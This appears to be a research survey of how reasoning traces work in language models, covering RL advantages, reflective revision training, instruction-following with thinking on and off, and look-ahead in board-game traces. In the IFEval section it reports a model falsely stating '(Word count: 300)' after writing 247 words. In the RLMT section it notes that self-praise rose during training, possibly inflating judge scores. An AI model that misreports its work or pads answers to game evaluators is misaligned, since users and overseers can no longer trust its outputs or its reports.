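Suppose a model writes five responses to one problem, earning +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. If only one response is correct, the mean reward is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.894. The correct response then has an advantage of (1 + 0.6) / 0.894 = +1.79, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.45. If four are correct, each of those has an advantage of +0.45, and the wrong one has −1.79. If all five earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the update.

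Rare successes therefore get the largest boost, and they mostly come from hard problems. Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 responses from the original model for each of 256 problems and divided them into groups of five. They rated how thinking-like each response was by comparing the probability the original model gave it in the two modes. The table shows how often a response of each kind was rated more thinking-like than another response from the whole sample.

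| Correct responses in the group | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Win rate if correct | Win rate if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.79 | −0.45 | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| 2 | +1.10 | −0.73 | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| 3 | +0.73 | −1.10 | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| 4 | +0.45 | −1.79 | 40.5% | 38.0% |

The fall from the top row to the bottom may only mean that hard problems lead to more thinking-like responses. Comparing correct and wrong responses within a row avoids this confusion, because both come from the same groups. The correct responses were more thinking-like in every row, though only by 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points.

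The researchers then made a single training update with these advantages. It moved the model's activations 0.75% of the way to thinking mode, along the direction that separates the two modes. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, the activations moved slightly the other way. Small shifts like this could add up over many updates, but the researchers tested only the first.

### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

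Qwen3 already had a thinking mode to draw on. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a base model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) models an agent that can either act or think, where thinking earns no reward and only changes which of its existing ways of acting it will follow. The paper proves that a step of idealised training will make the agent choose to think only if thinking switches it to a way of acting that already earns more reward. Once fully trained, the agent in this model stops thinking, because it acts well without it and thinking only delays the reward. This last result may not apply to language models, which can use a written trace to carry out more steps than fit into one forward pass.

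Much of the experimental evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning score higher than their base models when k is small, but that the base models often catch up when k is large. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an example with 29 school maths problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved 23.5% of them at k = 1 and all 29 at k = 64.

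Small changes to the text can also recover much of the benefit of training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, which scored 10.0% on 120 AIME problems, with a trained version that scored 19.3%. As the base model wrote, they substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not produce the rest of the gain, so the useful changes involve more than reflective vocabulary.

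*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a stronger effect, finding that fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart. Zhang and colleagues gained nothing by extending their opening to "Alright, I". Both results suggest that an opening can cue a way of writing the base model can already produce, but they differ in how much this helps.

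A pattern can also become more common because a model has learned when to use it. *Select and Improve* (2026) took models that already had two styles of reasoning and trained them on different mixtures of problems. Afterwards, the share of forward-style reasoning closely matched the share of problems that suited it. Likewise, a model might backtrack more after training because backtracking suited the training problems.

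*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), however, cites two studies in which long training, or tasks that require combining skills, produced behaviour that the base model didn't show even when sampled many times. In the study of the 29 problems, a further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under lenient grading. The researchers count this as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

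Pass@k has weaknesses as well. With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a short numerical answer by luck or bad reasoning. It can also miss a solution even when every step is familiar. If a solution needs 20 decisions and the base model makes each one correctly half the time, it will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. Training the model to find this solution routinely would amplify familiar steps, but users would see a new ability.

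Amplification therefore seems to better describe short training runs on small models, which supply most of the evidence. The case for new learning is stronger for long runs and for problems at the edge of what the base model can do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also draws this distinction. Almost none of this work covers open-ended chat, where there is no answer key for computing pass@k.

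## Does planning in the trace improve open-ended answers?

Models that write a trace do far better on maths problems than models that answer at once, but the difference almost disappears on writing tasks, at least for some widely used open-weight models. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking and non-thinking models on two writing benchmarks and two sets of maths problems. WritingBench has over 1,200 tasks, from stories to legal documents, and a model trained for the purpose scores each response on five criteria. HelloBench requires long responses, such as summaries and answers to open questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored these. The maths sets, MATH500 and AIME 25, have known answers.

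Each cell gives the score without thinking, the score with it and the relative change.

| Models | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH500 | AIME 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 → 71.8 (+0.8%) | 71.9 → 72.2 (+0.4%) | 86.8 → 96.4 (+11.1%) | 20.9 → 67.3 (+221.5%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 → 79.1 (+1.2%) | 79.8 → 80.4 (+0.7%) | 88.2 → 97.5 (+10.5%) | 24.6 → 73.9 (+200.4%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and R1-0528 | 78.8 → 79.0 (+0.3%) | 77.4 → 78.0 (+0.7%) | 92.2 → 98.8 (+7.2%) | 43.9 → 87.5 (+99.3%) |

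Only the Qwen3-8B row compares a single model in its two modes. The other rows compare separately released models, so differences in their training could also affect the scores.

The percentages exaggerate the contrast because a score of 71 can't triple the way a score of 21 can. A fairer measure is how much of the gap to 100 thinking closes. For Qwen3-8B, thinking closed 73% of the gap on MATH500 (9.6 of 13.2 points) but only 2% on WritingBench (0.6 of 28.8). A score of 100 may be impossible for writing, but GPT-5 scored 85.9 on WritingBench, so Qwen3-8B had plenty of room to improve.

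To find out why, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the traces for Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviours and for summaries of progress. Subgoal setting, such as listing the sections to write, dominated the WritingBench traces. Verification and backtracking, which Claude judged important for getting MATH500 problems right, were largely absent from them. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that models check their work less on ill-structured problems.

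Liu and colleagues conclude that the missing checks help to explain the small gains. The labels alone can't establish this, because a model may skip checks on a writing task when it has nothing definite to check against. Still, anyone can check a response for a missing section, a repeated paragraph or a wrong citation, so the researchers trained models to look for such faults and fix them.

### Teaching a model to revise

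The researchers began with 20,000 creative-writing requests from Wang and colleagues' dataset of reverse-engineered traces and 10,000 requests for research reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a scoring guide for each request, covering what the response had to include and general qualities such as fluency. The researchers kept the requests on which a Qwen3 model scored furthest below a reference response, using 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 5,000 for reinforcement learning.

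Two models then produced the training traces in a loop:

1. The writer model thinks about the request and drafts a response.
2. The judge model scores the draft against the guide and explains its faults.
3. The writer turns these comments into thoughts of its own, which name a problem and propose a fix. The prompt encourages phrases such as "Wait, I found that...".
4. The writer revises the draft and the judge scores it again. The new reflection stays in the trace only if the score has gone up.
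5. The loop stops when the score reaches a target, or after at most three rounds.

The finished trace contains the writer's first thoughts, the whole first draft and the reflections that were kept. The final version becomes the response. The reflections look like the writer's own second thoughts but come from the judge's comments, much as those in the reverse-engineered traces come from an outside source. Still, each reflection that was kept led to a version the judge scored higher.

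In an illustration from the paper, a user asks for a plan for a shopping centre's anniversary week, with a total budget of 500,000 yuan. A light show overlaps with a celebrity event in the same plaza, so after the first reflection the revision moves the light show to the evening. Fixing one part of a long response can easily break another, and later reflections raise the celebrities' fees by 20,000 yuan and the digital budget by 10,000 with no matching cut shown elsewhere. The budgeting score still rises from 5 to 10.

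The researchers used these traces for SFT. In the reinforcement learning that follows, DeepSeek-V3.1 scores the response by comparing it with the reference. This answer reward, Rₐ, is 1 if the response is better, 0.5 if it is equally good and 0 if it is worse. DeepSeek-V3.1 also extracts each reflection from the trace and asks three questions:

- Is the problem real?
- Does the proposed revision fit the scoring guide?
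- Does the response carry out the revision?

A reflection earns +1 if every answer is yes and −1 otherwise. The process reward, Rₚ, is the average over all reflections, and the total reward is

R = αRₐ + (1 − α)Rₚ if Rₐ > 0, and R = Rₐ otherwise

with α set to 0.25. Suppose a response beats its reference and three of its four reflections pass. Then Rₚ is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, and the total is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. A response that only equals its reference, but has four good reflections, gets 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875. As written, then, the formula can favour careful revision over a better response. A response that loses to its reference gets 0, so the model can't earn points by elaborately revising something poor.

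The table shows how Qwen3-8B scored after different kinds of training. The last column applies the three questions to its reflections on WritingBench.

| Training | WritingBench | Quality of research reports | Reflection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 71.8 | 5.98 | – |
| SFT on the final responses without traces | 76.7 | 6.60 | – |
| SFT on a larger Qwen3 model's outputs | 78.8 | 6.60 | – |
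| SFT on the reflective traces and responses | 80.7 | 7.19 | 0.586 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the answer reward only | 82.2 | 7.46 | 0.660 |
| The same, with the process reward added | 83.8 | 7.80 | 0.805 |

SFT raised the WritingBench score by 8.9 points. Training on the final responses alone accounts for 4.9 of them, and adding the reflective traces accounts for the other 4.0. This compares reflective traces with no traces, so it can't show that reflection works better than ordinary planning. Training on the larger Qwen3 model's outputs, which include ordinary traces, is closer to a fair comparison, and it scored only 1.9 points lower. But those outputs also contain different responses, so the traces may not explain the whole gap.

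The process reward added 1.6 points on WritingBench and shortened the traces by about 20%. It improved the reflection score most, as expected, since training rewarded the same three things that score measures. On a translation benchmark, accuracy rose from 23.2 to 23.5, while fluency and appropriateness each fell by less than 0.1.

Rewarding the trace can also make results worse. When Bhaskar and colleagues had their preference reward model score the trace together with the response, the average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. They suggest the reward model was poorly suited to judging traces. Asking specific questions about each reflection may avoid this problem, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

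On WritingBench, about 70% of the useful revisions improved qualities such as completeness, clarity or depth, 20% corrected facts or logic, and 10% brought the response into line with the request. Much of the measured benefit on writing therefore depends on what a judge considers good. In research reports, where the model had source material to check against, 35% of the useful revisions corrected facts or logic.

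### Which instructions does thinking help with?

A program, rather than a judge, can check some requirements in an open-ended request, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts with such requirements. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran the benchmark on five Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, keeping the weights and prompts the same.

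Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which the models met every requirement by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 5.2% of prompts went from fail to pass with thinking, and 6.5% went from pass to fail.

Senthil Kumar grouped the 25 types of requirement into three classes. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, when thinking is on. The "similar length" column includes only pairs of responses whose word counts differ by no more than 20%.

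| Class | Examples | Qwen3 | Qwen3, similar length | Four Hunyuan models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Total word count, limit on a letter, number of placeholders | +5.3 | +3.6 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision (9 types) | No commas, all lower case, exact final phrase | −8.5 | −1.8 | −9.6 to −5.3 |
| Neutral (11 types) | Number of sentences, required keywords, a title | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

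Senthil Kumar defined the classes after the Qwen3 results were in, and put a type in Precision because thinking consistently made performance on it worse. The Qwen3 columns therefore partly reflect this sorting. Tencent's four Hunyuan models are a better test because the classes were already fixed. Thinking helped with Planning and hurt Precision in all four, though it didn't lower any model's overall pass rate.

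The class names are only rough descriptions, though. Counting words is in Planning, but counting sentences, paragraphs and bullet points is in Neutral because the effect of thinking on these varied across Qwen3 models.

Length explains much of the harm to Precision. Thinking made some responses considerably longer, and each extra sentence is another chance to break a rule such as "use no commas". When the responses with and without thinking are of similar length, the drop shrinks from 8.5 points to about 2, though this comparison leaves out the cases in which thinking changed the length most. The harm is real even if length causes it, because a user who asked for no commas still gets one.

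*SyntaxBench* (2026) provides some supporting evidence from newer models on character-level tasks. Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when the prompt contained one example, and Gemma4-31B performed almost identically with and without thinking on four tasks that it already did nearly perfectly.

*CreativeBench* (2026) also found that the benefit depends on the task. A reasoning mode helped very little when models had to combine ideas from different fields, but significantly when they had to find new solutions within given constraints. Part of the score depends on whether the solution works, so this is closer to problem-solving than to essay writing.

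### When the model plans correctly and still fails

A model might fail to meet a requirement because its trace never deals with it. To test this, Senthil Kumar measured how relevant each trace was to the requirement. The method splits the trace into overlapping windows of text. A cross-encoder, a small model trained to rank search results, reads each window together with a description of the requirement and scores how well they match. The trace gets the score of its best window:

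relevance(z, c) = max CE(w, c) over all windows w in z

where z is the trace, c is the requirement and CE is the cross-encoder's score. In a check on 50 examples, the actual requirement scored higher than a randomly chosen one 49 times. The score shows whether some part of the trace discusses the requirement, but not whether what it says is right.

Relevance was a poor predictor of success. Its average correlation with meeting the requirement was 0.15 for Neutral, 0.02 for Planning and −0.05 for Precision. Even the highest of these accounts for only about 2% of the variation in success. For Planning, traces were most relevant on average in the 39 cases where the model failed with thinking on but succeeded with it off. Their mean relevance was 2.82, compared with 0.99 when both modes succeeded.

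The result for Precision depends on the measure. A simpler one, which compares numerical representations of the two texts, gave a correlation of 0.21.

In one case from the paper, a user asks Qwen3-1.7B for two poems about the joy of having dyed hair, with at least 300 words in total. The trace divides the target correctly, into at least 150 words for each poem. It also proposes images and a rhyme scheme and mentions the separator the user wants between the poems. Its relevance score is 6.84, far above the Planning average of about 1.1. The response has 247 words but ends with "(Word count: 300)".

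The plan was sound, but the model didn't carry it out and then wrote that it had. The trace contains no draft of the poems, so the model had nothing to count before it responded. It could still have added another 53 words before the final note, but only if it had kept track of the length as it wrote. The R2-Write traces may have an advantage here because they include a complete draft that the model can examine before it responds.

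Senthil Kumar calls this an execution gap and gives a second example that seems to have a different cause. Qwen3-4B has to write a rubric for assessing an employee, using the letter i fewer than six times. In its trace, the model checks the planned wording for the letter but wrongly counts one in "Teamwork" and none in "Reliability". It counts only the headings to reach a total of five, and the response contains 69. Better execution wouldn't have helped, because the count was already wrong in the trace. Both traces get high relevance scores, so the measure can't distinguish a good plan that the model didn't follow from a bad plan that it followed.

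Senthil Kumar also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For each requirement that the model met in only one mode, the experiment took activations from the successful mode as the model read the prompt. It copied them into the failing mode, one part of one layer at a time, and the model then wrote a new response. At least one patch fixed the failure in 52% of Precision cases but only 31% of Planning cases.

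Since the patches carried over only what happened before the trace began, this fits the idea that thinking helps with Planning through work done while the model writes the trace. But the copying went in opposite directions for the two classes, so the comparison isn't symmetrical. Patching the two main kinds of component also worked almost equally often, so some of the fixes may have come from disturbing the model and getting a different response by luck. Patches taken from unrelated prompts would help show how often this happens.

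### Why does thinking help more in RLMT?

In RLMT, the model writes a trace first, but a preference reward model scores only the response. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models trained this way beat models with matching training but no traces by roughly 3 to 8 points on chat benchmarks. Liu and colleagues found differences of only 0.2 to 0.9 points on writing. No experiment has established why the first gap is larger, but the studies differ in several ways that could explain it.

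The most likely reason is what the models learned to think about. RLMT rewards responses to real chat requests, so it strengthens whatever in the trace makes those responses better. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models trained to think about maths did poorly on the same benchmarks. On WildBench, where scores range from −100 to 100, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces scored −10.2, while one of the same size trained with RLMT scored 38.1.

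Asking a model to plan without training it to do so didn't help either. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was told to plan before responding, its WildBench score fell from 16.3 to −14.5.

The baselines also differ. Bhaskar and colleagues trained separate models with and without traces, whereas the two modes of Qwen3-8B share weights. Training with traces might therefore also improve Qwen3-8B's responses when thinking is off, narrowing the gap between modes. This is a guess, though Zhu and colleagues' work on thinking leakage shows that habits can carry over from one mode to the other.

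Comparing separately trained models doesn't show how much the trace contributes to a particular response. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by cutting the RLMT model's traces from an average of about 260 tokens to fewer than 128. Its WildBench score dropped from 38.1 to 23.5, so the model clearly depended on its longer traces. But its non-thinking counterpart scored 33.2, which suggests that the interruption itself probably lowered the score and that only part of the drop came from losing the planning.

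The benchmarks also measure different things. WildBench and AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark, compare each response with one from a reference model, while WritingBench scores each response on its own. If thinking made almost every response slightly better, a model could win many more comparisons while its average score barely rose. This is also an inference, but it is consistent with what Bhaskar and colleagues found on a creative-writing benchmark that uses an absolute score. They compared four pairs of models that had a warm start, each pair consisting of an RLMT model and its non-thinking counterpart. Thinking changed the score by −3.3, +0.7, +3.0 and +4.8 points.

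On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, the thinking model did worse than its counterpart in three of those four pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 75.6 to 57.1 after SFT and RLMT, while the chat scores it got from judges rose sharply. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which has trouble telling whether a response followed an instruction such as avoiding commas.

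The judging is another source of doubt, because language models scored the chat and writing benchmarks and may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the share of responses that included self-praise, such as "comprehensive", rose by 22 percentage points in a thinking model and by 11 in its non-thinking counterpart. If self-praise raises the judges' scores, part of the gain does not come from better planning.

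Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a blind human evaluation on 50 WildBench prompts. The thinking model's response ranked above its counterpart's on 31 of them (62%). This agrees with the automated judges, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

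## Is the look-ahead written in a trace real search?

Chat benchmarks can show whether thinking improved a response, but not whether the model compared the consequences of its options before choosing one. Board games and puzzles make this easier to check. A model playing a game often writes something like "If I play here, they have to block there, and then I can threaten the corner". This looks like search, the method chess programs use.

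Search starts from a state, which in a board game is the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. The player picks some candidate moves, works out the state each one leads to, and may do the same for the opponent's replies and its own next moves. These moves and states form a tree, whose breadth is the number of candidate first moves and whose depth is the number of moves in the longest sequence. The player then judges the final position of each sequence and chooses the first move with the best outcome, assuming that the opponent also plays well. Even a trace that contains a large tree is not search in this sense if the model picks its move for some other reason.

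In a game, the rules determine what each move leads to, and the response is a single move, so anyone can see whether it has changed. For small games, a program can also work out the best move. Someone could describe the week of dinners the same way, with each unfinished menu as a state and each dinner as a move, but no rule determines how the user would react to lentil soup on Monday.

### Turning prose into a tree

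In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play each other at four-in-a-row. Players take turns claiming any empty square on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. They avoided chess because models have seen so much of it in training that they could rely on memory. Thirteen of the models returned only summaries of their traces, so the analysis covers 9,696 traces from the other 14.

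GPT-5 read each trace and listed the moves that the model explicitly considered. The paper gives this example, in which each pair of numbers is a row and a column:

[[(2,4), [(1,3)], [(2,2)]], [(0,3)]]

The model considered two first moves, (2,4) and (0,3). For (2,4) it also considered two replies by the opponent, (1,3) and (2,2). The tree therefore has a breadth of two and a depth of two.

Suppose the positions have the following values, where a higher number is better for the model. (The values are invented.)

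| Position after | Value |
|---|---|
| (2,4) | 3 |
| (2,4), then the reply (1,3) | −1 |
| (2,4), then the reply (2,2) | 2 |
| (0,3) | 1 |

A player who looks only at the position right after each first move chooses (2,4), because 3 is more than 1. Chen and colleagues call this rule myopic. A player who uses the full tree expects the opponent to choose the more damaging reply, so (2,4) is worth only −1 and (0,3) is better. This way of passing values back up a tree is called minimax.

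To compare the rules with real moves, the researchers turned the values into probabilities:

P(move) = e^V(move) / sum of e^V over all candidate moves

The myopic rule gives (2,4) a probability of 88%, and the full-tree rule gives it 12%. If the model plays (2,4), the myopic rule has predicted it better. A third rule mixes the two:

V = (1 − γ) × value of the position now + γ × value after the opponent's best reply

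With γ at 0.5, (2,4) is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1, which ties with (0,3). Fitting γ to a model's moves therefore measures how much deeper positions affect its choices. The study calculated a position's value from features such as rows of two and three, with weights fitted to each model's choices.

The extraction seems reliable enough for this purpose. A person drew the trees for 140 traces by hand, and GPT-5 found the same depth in 98.6% of them and exactly the same tree in 75%. Most mismatches were small. GPT-5 missed deeper moves somewhat more often, but it added about as many as it missed.

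### Broad trees and shallow choices

Most of the written search was shallow. In the 140 hand-drawn trees, 800 of the 1,150 moves were first moves. Each model's average depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, with a mean of 1.78.

In an earlier study, van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people look four to six moves ahead in the same game, with experts looking further. But people don't write traces, so the researchers inferred search depth by fitting a search model to people's moves. The two figures measure different things, and comparing them would also miss any look-ahead that a language model did without writing it down.

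Models that wrote larger trees won more games. Breadth predicted the win rate, and depth added nothing detectable once the researchers accounted for breadth. This is weak evidence that depth doesn't help, because there were so few models and breadth and depth tended to rise together. GPT-OSS-120B, with the same weights, also wrote larger trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium. More thinking clearly helped it, though perhaps partly by helping it read the board.

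The evidence about how models choose is stronger. The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the full-tree rule alone. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general set of board features, γ was zero for ten models but between 0.21 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B, so these three may have given deeper positions some weight.

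The rule is also less short-sighted than the word "myopic" suggests. The value of a position depends partly on the opponent's rows of three, so the rule can reject a move that lets the opponent win on the next turn. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games.

Chen and colleagues then edited the traces of three models and made each model choose again without further thinking. Deleting the final decision and the discussion of the chosen move changed the move on 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of turns. Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed it on at most 1.2% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs that mentioned first moves and no later ones, the change rate fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Adding paragraphs about the opponent's replies lowered it by at most 2.1 more percentage points.

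They conclude that the deeper text has a negligible effect on the choice. However, a paragraph that mentions only a first move can contain a verdict such as "this looks strong", which the model may have reached by looking ahead. The edits show that the model can do without the deeper text once it has the verdict, but they don't show that the look-ahead had no influence on the verdict.

### Reinforcement learning makes the tree broader

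Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small chess models whose traces consist entirely of moves, so there was no prose to interpret. The models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters and first learned from human games. For the warm start before reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled several continuations of a puzzle, merged those that began with the same moves into a tree, and wrote out the tree line by line. The models learned to write such a tree and then a solution. Reinforcement learning then gave them 1 point if every move of the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

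In two training runs, with models of 20 and 50 million parameters, the trees grew broader while their maximum depth stayed roughly flat. The moves in the trees got better, including the replies the models predicted for the opponent. The models also became more likely to list the correct move and to choose the best candidate they had listed. The written search became more useful, but solutions longer than five moves remained hard.

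This resembles what Gandhi and colleagues saw in Countdown, where reinforcement learning favoured trying combinations one after another rather than planning ahead. In the chess study, though, the warm-start examples had already shown the models how long a line of moves usually is. The flat depth may be due as much to those examples as to the difficulty of looking further ahead.

### The right move from the wrong board

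A model can also misdescribe the board and still play the best move. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe, a game small enough for a program to find the best moves in every position. The most successful model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose a best move about 8% of the time before reinforcement learning and about 76% afterwards.

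In one example, the model is playing O on this board:

```
O O X
X X .
. O X
```

According to the trace, O should take the empty square on the right, X will then have to block in the centre, and O can force a win. But X already holds the centre, and O can't win. The paper correctly counts the move as optimal, but the only other move is just as good, because X can win on either empty square and O can block only one.

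A second trace describes two Os and one empty square on a board that has one O and six empty squares. The move is again optimal, but four of the six possible moves are optimal, so a player choosing at random would have a two-in-three chance of picking one.

A third example is more convincing. The model is playing X and can win at once by taking the centre, which completes the middle row. It takes the centre, the best of its three legal moves, but in its trace it wrongly explains the move as a win along a diagonal where X has no other pieces and O holds a corner.

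The model can also lose by misreading the board. In another trace, it calls a board full when four squares are empty, then plays a move that lets its opponent win immediately. Across all the test positions, the model chose correctly 62.1% of the time when there was a single best move and 86.9% when there were several.

Nagar and Tan used probes to test what training had changed inside the models. They scored each probe on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed scored 1.000 before and after training. A probe for the strategic situation, such as whether the player had to block, scored 0.686 before and 0.684 after. When two boards were equivalent because one was a rotation or mirror image of the other, the model chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time.

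Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to make better use of facts already stated in the prompt and did not develop strategic concepts. But their probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the trace begins, so they would have missed any strategy a model worked out while writing the trace.

They also took pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and copied activations from one to the other at the point where the model answers. Copying from a late layer switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Information about the specific board therefore shapes the answer late in the network, but the experiment doesn't show how the model arrived at the move.

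### When traces get longer

If models write look-ahead only out of habit, they might write about as much of it at every step. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight thinking models simple video games with at most general hints about the rules. The models saw coloured objects on a grid and had to find out what each one did by acting. At every step they could read their earlier traces.

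The researchers plotted the length of DeepSeek V3.2's traces over 210 steps of a game called BAIT. The traces were long at the start of each attempt and whenever the model met a new kind of interaction, and they shrank during routine moves. The peaks also got smaller from level to level, as one would expect if the model planned when it needed to and then followed the plan. But this is only one run of one game, and a long trace might be full of description or repetition.

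After winning a level, some models in the study replayed the same route on the next attempt, even when their traces had described a shorter one. For example, a model might note that it could fetch the key first, but still go to the locked door, then to the key, then back to the door. This was rarer in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in DeepSeek's.

### Taking one step and covering every possibility

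To look ahead, a model must work out what a single action does and keep track of all the states that a series of actions could reach. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, argue that these are separate abilities. They tested 11 open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 questions about formal planning problems. Some questions asked which actions were possible in a given state or what an action would change. Others asked which states any series of actions could reach, or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way.

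The researchers borrowed a method from educational testing, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from patterns of right and wrong answers. The version that fitted best was

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the difficulty of the question for each, and σ turns a difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If a model has a 90% chance on the first part and a 30% chance on the second, it will answer correctly 27% of the time. Raising the first to 99% only brings this to about 30%.

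Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning and the second structural enumeration. Larger models and longer traces improved the first but did little for the second. An explanation with two abilities scored best on measures that penalise complexity, although explanations with three or four predicted unseen answers slightly better. The division into two is therefore a convenient summary, and the names are the researchers' interpretation.

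A further experiment tested that interpretation by giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the reachable states. On questions about what a plan could reach, its accuracy rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the programs contained errors. The supplied list didn't help on questions about the facts that every plan needs, where accuracy went from 53.8% to 52.3%.

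This division could help explain the shallow trees in four-in-a-row. A model that is good at single steps can judge the position after each candidate move, but looking further ahead means covering many more positions. Neither larger models nor longer traces helped much with that in Huang and colleagues' tests. But none of the models they tested is among the largest, and the strongest commercial systems may do better.

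### Shallow planning or learned patterns?

The models' moves depend on what they write, which supports the view that their planning is real but shallow. Deleting the discussion of a chosen move often changes the choice. The chess models also became better at both proposing moves and choosing among them.

Ignoring deep lines can also be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned not to trust their predictions of distant positions. If a model predicts each new position correctly 80% of the time, it will get every position in a five-move line right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

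But the same results could come from learned patterns. The myopic rule scores a position by counting pieces in rows, so it would also fit a model that had only learned which shapes tend to win. The candidates listed in a trace help predict the move, but they may only be moves the model already favoured. The tic-tac-toe traces show that a model can write confident look-ahead about a board that doesn't exist.

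Nagar and Tan also found that accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when they drew the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in words. They take this as a sign that the model depends on the form of the prompt. But a model that searched properly and misread the grid would also do worse, so the drop doesn't rule out real search.

A better test would use positions where the most attractive first move loses to a reply that is easy to overlook. Researchers could find traces that mention only a weak reply, replace that reply with the strong one, and remove any verdict on the move. The model should then abandon the move if it searches, but usually keep it if it relies on patterns. Researchers could also change the rules so that four in a row loses the game instead of winning it, in which case familiar shapes would point to the wrong moves.

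The equivalent in chat would be a request where a tempting early choice makes later ones harder, such as planning seven dinners for $60. A $30 roast on Monday looks fine by itself, but it leaves only $30 for the other six dinners. Researchers could add a sentence about the remaining budget to the trace and see whether the model changes Monday's meal or goes over $60.

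## Which steps of a trace change the answer?

Thinking models correct themselves and express doubt far more often than ordinary chat models, but neither habit is a strong sign that the answer will be right. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared 15 open-weight models on six benchmarks, three of them with images. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 traces for nine behaviours, and for each one the researchers calculated

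Lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent)

The first two columns of figures show how often a behaviour appeared, with ranges across benchmarks. The last column gives Lift in percentage points for the text-only models.

| Behaviour | Thinking models | Ordinary models | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 |
| Hypothesis testing (considering alternatives) | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 |
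| Acknowledging uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 |
| Confidence that fits the strength of the reasoning | 66% (MATH-500) | 68% (MATH-500) | +79.6 |

Thinking models and ordinary models planned about equally often, meaning that they broke the problem into explicit steps. On MATH-500 and a test of general knowledge, planning appeared in 87–91% of thinking models' traces and 84–92% of ordinary models' outputs.

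The very large Lift for well-judged confidence may be misleading. GPT-4o had access to the correct answers while it labelled the traces, so it probably tended to rate the reasoning as weak and the confidence as misplaced when an answer was wrong. The label may therefore partly reflect whether the answer was right.

Difficulty also distorts these figures, because hard problems produce both more doubt and more errors. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared traces of the same problem, using eight traces for each of 250 maths problems, doubt made almost no difference to a thinking model's accuracy (+0.6 points), while self-correction was associated with a gain of 27 points.

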